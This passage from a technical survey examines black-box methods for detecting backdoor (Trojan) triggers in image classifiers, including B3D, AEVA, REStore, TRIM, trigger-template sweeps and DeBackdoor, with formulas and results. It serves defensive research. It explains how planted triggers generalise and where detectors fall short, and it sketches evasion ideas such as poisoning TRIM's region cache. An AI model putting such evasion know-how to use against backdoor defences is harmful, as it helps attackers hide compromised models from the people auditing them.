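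The VGG-16 figures also count a Trojaned model as correctly classified when the detector flagged only wrong classes. This happened with three models for Neural Cleanse, four for B3D and six for B3D-SS. Counting these as errors would lower their scores to 97.0%, 95.0% and 94.5%, and would put both query-only detectors behind TABOR, which made no such mistakes.

B3D flagged all 129 Trojaned traffic-sign models and none of the clean ones, but it didn't always isolate the target class. In 58 of the Trojaned models, it flagged other classes along with the true target. Most of those 58 had one-pixel triggers. Dong and colleagues think that poisoning can create shortcuts to classes the attacker didn't choose. In one CIFAR-10 model, B3D flagged class 9 as well as the planted target, class 0. They examined the model and concluded that both Trojans were real.

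On ImageNet, B3D missed eight Trojaned models, seven of which had the same trigger pattern. The masks it recovered for that pattern had an average size of 86, compared with 23 and 57 for the other two patterns, although all three planted triggers covered 225 pixels. Detection thus depends on how small a trigger can be and still activate the backdoor, which the planted size only roughly predicts.

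B3D also detected Trojans planted in two other ways. It caught all 50 models in which the attacker had blended a 3 × 3 patch into the image at 20% strength, and 47 of 50 in which the attacker had left every label correct and distorted the poisoned images so that the network would rely on the trigger. But every patch in these experiments covered less than 1% of the image, and the search assumes that the trigger is a patch. A 2025 detector by Popovic and colleagues also needs only queries, but it generates candidate triggers by simulated annealing, a random search that does not estimate gradients.

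### One Trojan, many working triggers

The triggers B3D recovered often differed from the planted ones in position and colour, and on ImageNet they did not resemble the planted patterns. To find out why, Dong and colleagues took five CIFAR-10 models with one-pixel triggers, moved each trigger to every position in the image and measured its success rate there. Each model had learned its trigger in one place, but the pixel also worked well in many others. The effect was strong in a model trained with data augmentation, the usual practice of flipping and shifting training images at random. Augmentation moves the trigger along with the image, so the model learns to respond to it in many places.

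A search can therefore find any one of many working triggers. When Dong and colleagues planted two triggers for the same target class in one model, B3D flagged the model but recovered only one of the triggers.

A reconstructed trigger can differ from the planted one in colour as well as position. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a single 3 × 3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and repeatedly ran a white-box search from random starting points. The results formed a continuous range of patterns, many of which worked better than the planted one. A model with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the checkerboard with black and white swapped, and to some patterns between the two.

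Qiao and colleagues then trained a generator to produce this range of triggers, and tested it on 51 models, each with a different black-and-white pattern. Because they fixed the trigger size at 3 × 3, they could identify the target class from the success rate alone. The generated triggers worked on more than 94% of images for the true target and on fewer than 6% for any other class. Neural Cleanse and B3D let the size vary, so they have to compare sizes instead.

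Some of these triggers could be ordinary weaknesses of the network, unrelated to the Trojan. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) tested this by applying the same procedure to Trojaned and clean models. The procedure used gradients to exaggerate the features that a classifier responds to, and a person then chose suspicious patches of colour to use as stickers. In a Trojaned five-class model, the planted trigger worked on 72.6% of images, while the best new sticker, which looked very different, worked on 89.2%. In a separate study, five volunteers with no experience of Trojans used the procedure on a set of unfamiliar models. Their stickers worked on 97% of images with the Trojaned models and 6% with the clean ones.

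The network's activations provide more direct evidence. In each of their six models, Wang and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that reacted most strongly to the Trojan. In the traffic-sign model, the average activation of these neurons was 43 on clean images, 304 with the planted trigger and 270 with the recovered one. In the two face-recognition models where the recovered trigger appeared in a different part of the picture from the planted one, it still activated the same neurons, but only about half as strongly.

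Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, used this internal response to search for alternative triggers. They measured the average shift that the planted trigger causes in the network's last layer of features, then altered images to produce the same shift. On CIFAR-10, the networks assigned between 92% and 100% of the altered images to the target class, depending on the attack and the network. This evidence is weaker than that of Sun and colleagues because each alteration was tailored to one image, and such alterations often cause clean models to misclassify images too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated the Trojan in language models.

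This variety helps detection but makes repair harder. When Qiao and colleagues retrained Trojaned models to ignore a single recovered trigger, the planted one still worked on as many as 51% of images. Retraining on the whole range of triggers reduced that to 5.9%. Abad and colleagues tried a repair method that does not require knowing the trigger. It cut the planted triggers' success rate to between 9% and 21%, but newly made alterations still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images.

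A tester who can only query the model cannot retrain it but can screen its inputs. Dong and colleagues paste the recovered trigger onto each incoming image and measure how much the model's probabilities change. If the image already carries the attacker's sticker, the model already outputs "Stop", so the probabilities change little and the system rejects the image. On a clean speed-limit sign, the probabilities change sharply. This works even if the recovered trigger looks different from the planted one, as long as both lead to similar outputs. The AUROC for separating stickered images from clean ones was 0.996 on CIFAR-10 and 0.981 on the ImageNet subset. Genuine stop signs are the difficult case, because the model labels them "Stop" with or without the sticker.

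## What can be recovered when the model returns only a label?

A tester who receives only labels cannot calculate B3D's loss, which depends on the probability of the target class. The tester could instead count how many stickered signs the model labels "Stop", but this count is zero for almost every random sticker. Fifty random stickers would therefore all have the same loss, and the tester could not tell which pixels to change. The count starts to vary only when a sticker is already close to working.

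*AEVA*, which Guo and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2022, avoids this problem by taking one image at a time and looking for a small change that makes the model label it "Stop", which is easier than searching for a sticker. In a Trojaned model, the smallest such change should fall mostly on the few pixels where the trigger goes, while in a clean model it should spread across the picture.

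### From a sticker to a sparse change

Guo and colleagues start from the usual formula for a stickered image and rearrange it:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p = x + μ − m·x, where μ = m·p

Here μ is what the sticker adds to the picture, and m·x is what it covers up. Without the last term, only x + μ remains, which is an ordinary adversarial change. Leaving the term out makes little difference if the sticker is small. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and no derivative of the loss is larger than some constant C, then

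average of ℓ(t, f(x′)) ≤ average of ℓ(t, f(x + μ)) + C·‖μ‖₀

where ‖μ‖₀ is the number of entries of μ that are not zero. A change μ that touches few pixels and sends the images to class t therefore guarantees that a small sticker does so too.

The guarantee weakens on the way to a usable algorithm. The count ‖μ‖₀ equals the size of the mask only if the sticker has no black in it, because black has the value 0 and adds nothing to μ. Minimising a count is also computationally intractable, so Guo and colleagues replace it with the sum of the absolute values, ‖μ‖₁:

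minimise ℓ(t, f(x + μ)) + λ·‖μ‖₁

This sum can be much smaller than the count, so the result is no longer an upper bound. The derivation gives a reason to try the method, but doesn't prove that it works.

AEVA also solves this problem separately for each image, although the derivation averages over many. It therefore does not require one change to work on many images, and must use the shape of the change to tell a trigger from an ordinary adversarial example.

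### Estimating a gradient from labels

To minimise the new objective, the tester needs to know which pixels move an image toward "Stop". Labels can show this only at the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change is enough to alter the answer. AEVA gets there by blending a speed-limit sign x with a real stop sign x_t:

x ← (1 − α)·x + α·x_t

At α = 0 the model returns "Speed limit (50)", and at α = 1 it returns "Stop", so the label must change somewhere in between. AEVA finds that point by binary search, querying the midpoint and keeping the half in which the label changes. Ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth.

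It then adds 200 small random disturbances u_i to the blended image, one at a time. It records S_i = +1 if the model answers "Stop" and −1 if it gives any other label. With S̄ as the average of these values, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1/200) Σ (S_i − S̄)·u_i

If brightening a pixel moves the image toward "Stop", the disturbances that brighten it will get +1 more often and those that darken it will get −1 more often, so the products are mostly positive. For a pixel with no influence, the products tend to cancel. Far from the boundary, every S_i is the same, so S_i − S̄ is zero and so is the whole estimate.

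Guo and colleagues take this estimator from HopSkipJump, an earlier attack. As the disturbances shrink, its expected value approaches the true direction of the gradient, though not its length. Each estimate is rough, so the search needs many steps to make progress. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, which has 3,072 values, 200 disturbances near an almost flat boundary give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

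### What the lemmas prove

Guo and colleagues support the idea of a concentrated change with two lemmas about models much simpler than a deep network.

One result concerns a linear model trained with squared error. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. As the number of poisoned images grows without limit, the share of the change μ that falls outside the trigger's mask goes to zero. Poisoned images all have the same label regardless of the rest of the picture, so training on enough of them puts nearly all the weight on the trigger's pixels. A linear model's gradient points in the direction of its weights for every image, so the change falls on the same pixels.

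The limit assumes that poisoned images vastly outnumber clean ones, but in the experiments they made up about 10% of the training set. The proof also leaves out the penalty λ·‖μ‖₁. This matters because, if pixels could take any value, the input change that shifts a linear model's output with the smallest penalty would always be to the single pixel with the largest weight, even in a clean model. The lemma doesn't cover clean models, so it can't show that a sharp peak distinguishes a poisoned model from a clean one.

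The other lemma concerns kernel regression, which classifies an image by its similarity to each training image. Again with unlimited poisoned images, the *expected* change outside the mask goes to zero. Individual images can still change a lot, because brightening a pixel in one image can cancel out darkening it in another. In one case the proof covers, each pixel outside the mask moves to its average value in the data.

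The link to deep networks is a theoretical result that infinitely wide networks behave like kernel regression. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their lemma does not directly address a deep network, so they ran an experiment. They trained a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 trigger that had a success rate of 99.87%. The change had a sharp spike at the trigger's position for the target class, but not for a class without a Trojan.

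### From peaks to a verdict

Guo and colleagues scale each map of changes so that its absolute values sum to 1, and call its largest value the adversarial peak. They collected 1,000 maps in the same experimental setup and set a threshold T at the highest peak for any class without a Trojan. About 47% of the peaks for the target class were below T, so one image is not enough to identify it. They therefore take the highest peak from several images. If the peaks are independent, the chance that all k of them are below T is

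P(highest of k peaks < T) = 0.47^k

For six images this is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

The six peaks are probably not independent, because the images go through the same network and react to the same trigger. If a network learned its Trojan in a way that produces flat maps, more images won't help much. Suppose the chance of a low peak is 4% in half of all Trojaned models and 90% in the other half. The average is still 47%, but the chance that all six peaks are low is now about 27%, which is half of 0.9⁶ (53%) plus almost nothing from the 4% models. The 47% comes from a single setup, so we can't tell from it how much models differ.

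Taking the highest peak also raises the results for clean classes. If T is the highest of 1,000 clean peaks, the highest of n new clean peaks exceeds it with probability n/(n + 1,000). That is 0.6% for six images but 26% for 360, the number AEVA uses for each class of a ten-class model. Guo and colleagues suggest that T could be set higher because some target-class peaks are very large, though this would require more images.

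The final algorithm avoids a fixed T by comparing the classes of one model with each other. For each possible target class t, it does the following:

1. Take 40 clean images from each of the other classes.
2. Find a sparse change that sends each image to t, using estimated gradients.
3. Record the highest peak among the 40 images of each source class.
4. Add these peaks together to get a score for t.

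AEVA takes the same number of maxima for every class, so the clean scores rise together. It then applies the outlier test from Neural Cleanse and flags a class whose anomaly index exceeds 4, whereas Neural Cleanse uses a cut-off of 2. Guo and colleagues chose the higher cut-off using a separate set of clean and Trojaned models, which a buyer with a single model would not have.

The procedure takes many queries. A ten-class model needs 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 maps, and even one gradient estimate per map takes 720,000 queries in total. With 200 classes, the total is about 318 million. The tester can reduce this by using fewer source classes. On a 200-class dataset, AEVA still detected most Trojans with images from only eight classes.

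### AEVA's results

Guo and colleagues trained 240 Trojaned and 240 clean models on each of three datasets, dividing them among five network designs. They planted the Trojans in four ways, with 60 models for each method on each dataset. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images. A Trojaned model counts as correctly identified only if AEVA flagged the target class and no other.

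| Models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned: solid 4 × 4 square | 86.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Trojaned: faint 4 × 4 square | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Trojaned: correct labels on poisoned images | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Trojaned: nearly invisible trigger | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| All Trojaned models | 91.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Clean models | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

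On CIFAR-10, AEVA got 20 of the 240 Trojaned models wrong. If peaks were independent and the 47% held for every model, 40 images from even one source class would make a flat result practically impossible. The errors are therefore evidence against taking the 1% figure literally, though not conclusive, because some of the 20 may be models in which AEVA found the target class but also flagged another. CIFAR-10 also has the fewest classes, so the outlier test has only ten scores to compare.

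AEVA did about as well as Neural Cleanse, even though Neural Cleanse had access to the model's weights. Across twelve combinations of dataset and attack, AEVA had the higher AUROC in six and Neural Cleanse in five, with one tie. DL-TND, a white-box detector from 2020, beat AEVA in all twelve. Its AUROC was always at least 0.992, while AEVA's ranged from 0.930 to 0.999. All these figures come from AEVA's designers, who tested models they had trained themselves.

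AEVA uses only the largest value in each map, so it can miss Trojans when several triggers share a target class and the changes divide among them. It classified 81.7% of Trojaned TinyImageNet models correctly with two triggers, but only 48.3% with three. Adding up the five largest values instead raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3%. AEVA also becomes unreliable when the trigger is large or when several classes are targets.

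Guo and colleagues argue that a faint trigger covering the whole image can be detected more simply, by adding random noise. If a weak pattern can send any image to the target class, every image must already lie close to the decision boundary, so noise should push many of them across. On CIFAR-10, noise of at most 0.025 changed the labels of 67.8% of clean images in models with a whole-image trigger, 1.41% in models with a faint 4 × 4 trigger, and 0.2% in clean models. A tester who sees only labels can run this check with a few hundred queries, but it works only for triggers that are both faint and very large.

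AEVA flags a suspicious class and produces a separate map for each image, with peaks that indicate where a trigger might be. It does not reconstruct a trigger as B3D does, and it does not measure how often a common sticker works on fresh images, so its flag is weaker evidence than a working sticker. To find a working sticker, the tester would have to try different patches at the position of the peak and count how many signs each one turns into "Stop".

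### Searching for a rare event

*REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) reconstructs triggers without estimating gradients. It treats a random change that activates the Trojan as a rare event, and searches for one using importance splitting, a method engineers use to estimate the probability of unlikely failures. It can be used whether the tester has raw scores, probabilities or only the top label.

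Importance splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a series of likelier ones. An event with a probability of one in ten billion is hard to find by random sampling, but about 33 steps that each have a probability of one half lead to the same place. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, describe a version that works as follows:

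1. Draw a few random candidates and give each a score that shows how close it is to the event.
2. Discard the candidate with the lowest score, and make that score the new minimum.
3. Copy a surviving candidate and alter it at random many times, keeping an alteration only if the score stays above the minimum.
4. Repeat until every candidate has reached the event, or until the number of steps shows that the event must be rarer than a chosen limit.

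Tit and colleagues used this method to find out how often random noise changes a network's answer for a given image. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the smallest probability of interest, while in plain random sampling it grows with 1/p. Checking for an event with a probability of one in ten billion takes at most 56 steps, or about 2,800 queries, with two candidates and about 50 alterations per step.

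To search for a sticker in this way, a tester could use random stickers as candidates and score each by its average probability of "Stop" on fifty signs. With labels alone, the score could be the number of signs that become "Stop". Counting over many signs recovers some of the detail that a single label lacks, because a sticker that works on three signs scores higher than one that works on two. But the scores can't guide the search until some sticker changes at least one label, because until then they are all zero.

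Le Roux and colleagues use the recovered trigger both to decide whether the model has a Trojan and to clean incoming images before the model classifies them. They tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a large collection of faces, and concluded that it cleans images almost as well as more complex defences. In a keynote talk, *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence*, Kallas (2025) gives a true-positive rate above 95%, a false-positive rate below 3% and a running time of about 50 seconds per model. The talk does not separate these rates by attack or by type of access, so they don't show how much accuracy a tester loses with labels alone.

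### What a suspicious input adds

All these searches start from clean images and have to reconstruct the trigger without an example of it. Once a model is in use, however, an attacker can activate the Trojan only by submitting an image that contains the trigger. If the tester can examine that image, they only have to find the part that activates the Trojan, instead of searching 10^65 possible patterns.

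Labels are much more informative when the tester already has a sign with the trigger sticker on it. Nearly all random stickers added to a clean sign leave the label unchanged. But when the tester covers up parts of the stickered sign, the label stays "Stop" until the sticker is covered and then changes immediately, so a few dozen queries may be enough to locate the sticker.

*Lite-BD* (2026) separates black-box defences that test a model from those that detect or purify individual inputs. Kallas explains that STRIP, an input detector, repeatedly disturbs an incoming image and checks whether the model's output stays suspiciously stable. When the system has to return an answer, the input can be purified instead. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (2023) presents ZIP, which degrades the whole image, for example by blurring it, to destroy any trigger, then restores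 the lost detail with an image generator. *Mask and Restore* (2023) instead looks for possible triggers in the image and repairs it with a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden parts of a picture.

TRIM, the method that *Beyond Small Patches* presents, tests each part of the image separately. It needs only labels from the suspect model and no clean images, though it does use other networks that anyone can download. For each incoming image, it works as follows:

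1. Divide the picture into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and parts of objects.
2. Set aside regions that cover more than 25% of the picture, since they probably show the main object or the background.
3. Fill in each remaining region, one at a time, with plausible content based on its surroundings.
4. Query the model with each altered picture, and flag a region if the label changes.
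5. Fill in all the flagged regions together and return the model's label for the result.

A changed label shows that a region matters to the model's decision, but many legitimate features matter too. Filling in the "5" on a speed-limit sign could turn "Speed limit (50)" into another class without any Trojan. The size limit protects the sign as a whole but not a small digit on it. With TRIM, the model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 91.9% to 85.8%, averaged over five attacks.

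In return, the average attack success rate fell from 97.9% to 3.8%. ZIP reduced it to 35.2% and had lower clean accuracy. On ten classes from ImageNet, TRIM cut the average from 78.5% to 5.1%. However, one of the five attacks succeeded only 10.5% of the time before any defence, which is about the rate expected from a trigger that has no effect when there are ten classes. Without that attack, the average fell from 95.5% to 4.8%.

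These comparisons used 3 × 3 triggers. *Beyond Small Patches* also tested more complicated ones:

| Trigger | Dataset | ASR without defence | ASR with TRIM | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate triggers | CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| One trigger in several scattered parts | CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| A different pattern for each image | CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
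| A semantic trigger (VSSC) | ImageNet, ten classes | 91.6% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

The good result with two triggers may not hold for every two-trigger attack. If either sticker alone is enough to produce "Stop", filling in one of them leaves the label unchanged, and TRIM flags neither. The size limit also rules out triggers that fill a large region, such as a colour filter. *Beyond Small Patches* reports the lowest success rates with limits of 20% to 30%, and therefore uses 25%. A tester who did not know the attack could not tune the limit this way.

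Speed depends mainly on how TRIM fills in the regions. Each reconstruction takes about 5.9 seconds with an image generator and 0.02 seconds with a simple method that spreads neighbouring colours inward. TRIM also saves time by storing the result for each region it examines and reusing it when a similar region appears. After 1,000 images, it had to fill in only 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on the ImageNet classes.

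An attacker could also exploit this memory. If the attacker first submits a real stop sign with the sticker on it, filling in the sticker does not change the label, so TRIM stores the sticker as harmless. TRIM could then skip the check when the same sticker appears on a speed-limit sign.

When TRIM flags the right region, it isolates the planted trigger itself, which searches from clean images are not guaranteed to do. TRIM uses the region only to clean the picture, but a tester could also cut it out, paste it onto fifty other signs and count how many the model labels "Stop". A high count would be evidence that the model has a Trojan, rather than just a suspicion about one image.

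## How does searching a described family of triggers work?

B3D can give every pixel of a sticker its own colour, so it has to work out thousands of numbers. A tester who guesses what kind of trigger the attacker used has far fewer to find. A trigger template describes a family of triggers by a set of parameters. Solid squares, for example, need only six: a size, two coordinates and three colour values. The tester searches over those six numbers and ignores every pattern outside the family.

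The guess can be inexact because a Trojaned model usually responds to many triggers besides the planted one, and the template only has to contain one of them. A template search can also test a model before anyone uses it. TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches*, needs no template, but it works only once the model receives an input that contains the trigger.

### Which properties of a trigger matter

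Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) developed a simple search of this kind in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*. The search first appeared in *TAD* (2021). They worked mainly with classifiers from the TrojAI programme that recognise invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* describes the 1,008 models in the training collection as more than 99% accurate. Half had Trojans. The trigger was either a single-coloured polygon with up to 12 sides, like a Post-it note on a sign, or an Instagram-style photo filter.

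To decide what to search for, Zhang and colleagues changed one property of the planted polygons at a time and measured how often the model still gave a wrong answer.

| Property changed | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Location | 100% |
| Shape | 80–100% |
| Colour | 0–100% |
| Size | 0–100% |
| Rotation | 0–100% |

They concluded that size and colour matter most and that the other three matter little. The table's entry for rotation doesn't fit that conclusion, but the entry may be a mistake. A rotated polygon is just another shape, so the range for rotation should be close to the 80–100% for shape.

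Zhang and colleagues attribute the result for location to convolution, in which these networks apply the same small filters all over an image. The training may also have contributed, because the triggers in this collection had random locations on the sign. But location matters more when the other properties are only approximately right, which an experiment can't show if it changes one property and keeps the rest correct. When the researchers pasted on squares instead of the planted polygons, most of the squares that worked were in one of the four places they tried.

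### The sweep step by step

Since shape matters little, Zhang and colleagues replace every polygon with a solid square. They divide the image into quarters and use the centre of each quarter as a location. The search then works as follows:

1. Pick a colour at random.
2. Make squares of that colour in nine sizes.
3. For each class, paste the squares onto the clean images of that class and query the model.
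4. Count an answer if its score is above a threshold and its label is not the true class.
5. Flag the model if the count for any class exceeds a limit.
6. If no class exceeds it, pick another colour and repeat, up to four colours in all.

With all four locations, the sweep covers up to 4 × 9 × 4 = 144 stickers. With ten images per class, that makes up to 1,440 queries per class. One location is enough for a quick check. Using all four gave the best accuracy but took about three times as long.

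Because the algorithm applies a threshold to the score, the tester needs the model's scores as well as its labels. The threshold also excludes low-confidence answers, which a sticker can cause just by hiding part of the sign. Zhang and colleagues describe the symptom of a Trojan as a strong bias toward one class, but their published algorithm counts a confident change to any wrong class.

A model that passes the polygon stage goes on to a second stage, which applies five Instagram filters to the clean images and counts confident changes in the same way. The attackers in the TrojAI collection had used the same five filters, so the filter stage tests only whether the tester can recognise a known trigger. The polygon stage comes first because a square sometimes activates a filter Trojan, but a filter does not activate a polygon Trojan.

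### How many colours are enough?

One random colour exposed 54.14% of the Trojaned models. If each new colour had the same chance with every model, four colours would expose

1 − (1 − 0.5414)⁴ = 95.6%

This is the best case for that average. The colours are drawn independently, but they are all tried on the same model, and some models respond to more colours than others. Suppose half of the models responded to 90% of colours and the other half to 18%. The average would still be 54%, but four colours would expose only about 77% of the models, because extra colours help little with the less responsive half.

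Trying more colours also raises the chance of flagging a clean model. In tests on 50 models with polygon Trojans and 50 clean models, detection accuracy rose until the fourth colour and then fell because of false alarms, so Zhang and colleagues stop at four.

### Results on 288 models

The main test used 288 models that the researchers had not used to develop the method. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes these models as adversarially trained, meaning their training included deliberately misleading images to make them harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues compared the sweep with ABS, a 2019 white-box detector that stimulates individual neurons and checks whether one can raise the score of a single class on any input.

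| Detector | Access | AUROC | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Scores | 0.903 | 0.318 ± 0.075 |
| ABS | Weights | 0.910 | 0.355 ± 0.072 |

The abstract gives an AUROC of 0.93 for the TrojAI data. The only reported result that rounds to this figure is 0.933, from a smaller test that included only filter Trojans.

Here the cross-entropy loss is low when the detector gives a high probability to the right verdict, Trojaned or clean. Zhang and colleagues call this loss the essential score and conclude that their method is better than ABS, but the two methods' 95% intervals overlap widely. ABS's AUROC is 0.008 higher, but that difference also means little, because the sweep's AUROC varies by about 0.02 with the random choice of colours.

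The sweep's lower loss may also come from well-chosen probabilities rather than better detection. Its algorithm returns one of two probabilities, one high and one low. With only two possible outputs and equal numbers of clean and Trojaned models, the AUROC equals the accuracy, so 0.903 would mean about 28 errors in 288 models. A detector that is right 90.3% of the time and always reports that confidence in its answer has a loss of 0.319, close to the figure Zhang and colleagues obtained.

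The tester needs models already known to be clean or Trojaned to set those two probabilities and to decide how many sizes must work. Zhang and colleagues compared clean and Trojaned models and found that a threshold of three sizes out of nine separated them best. The sweep queries the suspect model as a black box, but a buyer who has only that model could not have tuned the sweep. On two batches of 100 training models, the sweep's AUROC was 0.94 and 0.96, somewhat higher than on the 288.

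Still, a search through 144 plain squares did about as well as a method that examines neurons, and took about 22 minutes per model.

### What a failed sticker can reveal

The sweep picks each colour without regard to earlier results. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculate how well such a search can do. The tester draws L stickers at random from a template, tries each on r fresh images and accepts any sticker whose measured success rate reaches a threshold τ. Let ρ be the chance that a random sticker really works this well, and suppose that no sticker's true success rate is closer to τ than η. Then

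P(failure) ≤ (1 − ρ)^L + 2L·e^(−2rη²)

The first term is the chance that none of the L stickers works, and the second covers mistakes in measuring them. If 5% of stickers work and every success rate is at least 20 percentage points from the threshold, testing 74 stickers on 109 images each (8,066 queries) is enough to succeed with 95% probability. If only one sticker in a million works, the tester needs about 3.7 million stickers. Random sampling is therefore practical when working triggers are common in the template, as they were among solid squares for the TrojAI models, but not when they are rare.

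An adaptive search can do better because it also learns from stickers that fail. Hwang and Seok imagine a tester who knows that the suspect is one of H Trojaned models, each with exactly one working sticker, which no other model shares. If the tester learns only whether the answer is "Stop", each failure rules out one model, and the search takes H − 1 queries in the worst case. A tester who sees the full label may learn more, because the models may give different wrong answers to the same sticker.

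How much more depends on which models share an answer. Hwang and Seok built two collections in which every sticker has the same success rate on every model and each label is equally common across the collection. In the first collection, each wrong label rules out half of the remaining models, while in the second it may rule out only one model.

| Number of possible models | "Stop" or not | Labels, first collection | Labels, second collection |
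|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 23 | 4 | 7 |
| 48 | 47 | 5 | 15 |

They then trained image classifiers that behaved in these ways and confirmed the query counts for both collections. A real tester has no list of possible models, so these counts don't predict how many queries a real test would need. But they show that the stickers' success rates alone are not enough to determine how hard the search is.

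Probabilities can also show how close a failed sticker came to working. DeBackdoor, which Popovic and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, uses this information to improve a candidate trigger step by step.

### A smoothed success rate

DeBackdoor looks for the trigger with the highest attack success rate (ASR), but the ASR is a poor guide for the search because it depends only on labels. On a batch of 32 images, it can take only 33 values, and most small changes to a sticker don't change it.

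Popovic and colleagues therefore replace it with a smoothed version. For each image x, they take the margin

δ(x) = probability of the target class − highest probability of any other class

which is positive exactly when the model chooses the target. They then average an S-shaped function of the margin over the b images in the batch:

cASR = (1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λ·δ(x)))

The "c" in cASR stands for continuous. An image counts as nearly 1 if the target wins clearly, nearly 0 if it loses clearly and 0.5 if it ties. The constant λ sets how sharp the transition is. As λ grows, cASR approaches the plain ASR, and at λ = 0 it is always 0.5.

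Suppose λ is 10 and a sticker gives margins of −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 on three signs. The three terms are 0.02, 0.27 and 0.88, so the cASR is 0.39. A small change to the sticker moves the middle margin from −0.1 to −0.02, which raises the middle term to 0.45 and the cASR from 0.39 to 0.45. The plain ASR stays at one third, so the search needs the cASR to detect the improvement.

The cross-entropy loss in Neural Cleanse and B3D also changes smoothly, but it weights images differently. If the probability of "Stop" on one sign falls from 1% to 0.01%, that sign's loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Its term in the cASR barely changes, because each image contributes between 0 and 1. The cASR therefore stays close to the quantity that defines a successful Trojan, and Popovic and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9998 between the two.

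However, the paper's recommended value of λ, 0.6, is inconsistent with its reported results. A margin between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the highest possible cASR at that setting is 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65. The paper reports scores as high as 99.9%, which would require a λ of at least 6.9. The recommended value could work if the search used the model's raw scores, whose margins can be much larger than 1, but the formula is written for probabilities. Anyone who reimplements the method has to settle this first, because scores capped at 0.65 could never reach the 95% detection threshold.

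### Simulated annealing

DeBackdoor searches for a trigger separately for each target class. It starts with a random trigger from the template and repeats these steps, usually 10,000 times:

1. Make a small random change to the current trigger. For a patch, this may be a new value for one pixel, a new location or a new shape.
2. Calculate the cASR of the changed trigger on a batch of 32 clean images.
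3. If the cASR is higher, keep the change.
4. If it is lower, keep the change anyway with a probability p, and otherwise return to the previous trigger.

Without step 4, this would be hill climbing, which accepts only improvements. Hill climbing can get stuck at a local optimum, a trigger that no single small change improves even though a much better one exists. For example, a patch in the wrong corner may have to score worse before it can score better. Simulated annealing accepts some bad changes early on and fewer later. Importance splitting, the basis of the detector by Le Roux and colleagues, also alters candidates at random, but it rejects any that score below a minimum, which rises during the search.

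In the standard form of annealing, the probability of accepting a change that lowers the score by d is

p = e^(−d/T)

where T is called the temperature, by analogy with metal that cools slowly and settles into an orderly structure. DeBackdoor lowers it according to

T = ε·(1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

Here k is the current step, s is the total number of steps and ε controls how quickly the temperature falls. Take ε = 100 and s = 10,000 as an illustration, with a change that lowers the cASR by 0.02:

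| Step | Temperature | Chance of accepting the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 0.0097 | 13% |
| 9,000 | 0.0011 | practically 0 |

At the last step the temperature is exactly zero, so the search ends as hill climbing.

The guarantee that annealing will find the best trigger does not cover DeBackdoor's search, although Popovic and colleagues offer it as one reason why a black-box method can beat white-box ones. The classical proofs assume an unlimited number of steps and a temperature that, at step k, falls no faster than a constant divided by log k. On that schedule, the temperature would halve between steps 100 and 10,000. DeBackdoor's temperature falls roughly as 1/k once k is much larger than ε, and reaches zero after a fixed number of steps.

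A guarantee that needs unlimited steps would not mean much, because random sampling also finds a working trigger eventually if the template contains one, as Hwang and Seok's formula shows. Only experiments can show whether 10,000 steps are enough in practice.

Each class requires at least 10,000 × 32 = 320,000 queries, which took about a minute or less on the tester's own graphics processor. For a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, the total is almost 14 million, which would be a serious obstacle if the model were available only through a vendor's API.

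### Four templates

DeBackdoor has a separate template for each general type of trigger. For a 32 × 32 colour image, they differ greatly in size:

| Template | What the search adjusts | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Location, size, shape and colours of a solid patch | Depends on the size; 27 colour values for a 3 × 3 patch |
| Blend | Colour and strength of a pattern over the whole image | Up to 4,096 |
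| Warp | Shifts at the points of a small grid | 18 to 72 |
| Noise | A very faint pattern over the whole image | As for blend, within tighter limits |

The warp template is the best example of a compact description. It is modeled on WaNet, a 2021 attack that bends the image slightly. The template places a k × k grid of points over the image, gives each point a horizontal and a vertical shift, and interpolates between the points to get a shift for every pixel. A 4 × 4 grid has only 32 numbers, but it changes the whole picture, and the changes look different on every image. A search for a patch would be unlikely to reproduce them.

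The blend template, by contrast, leaves as many numbers to find as Neural Cleanse does. It restricts the trigger's type and strength more than the size of the search. DeBackdoor can still search it because many different patterns activate the same Trojan.

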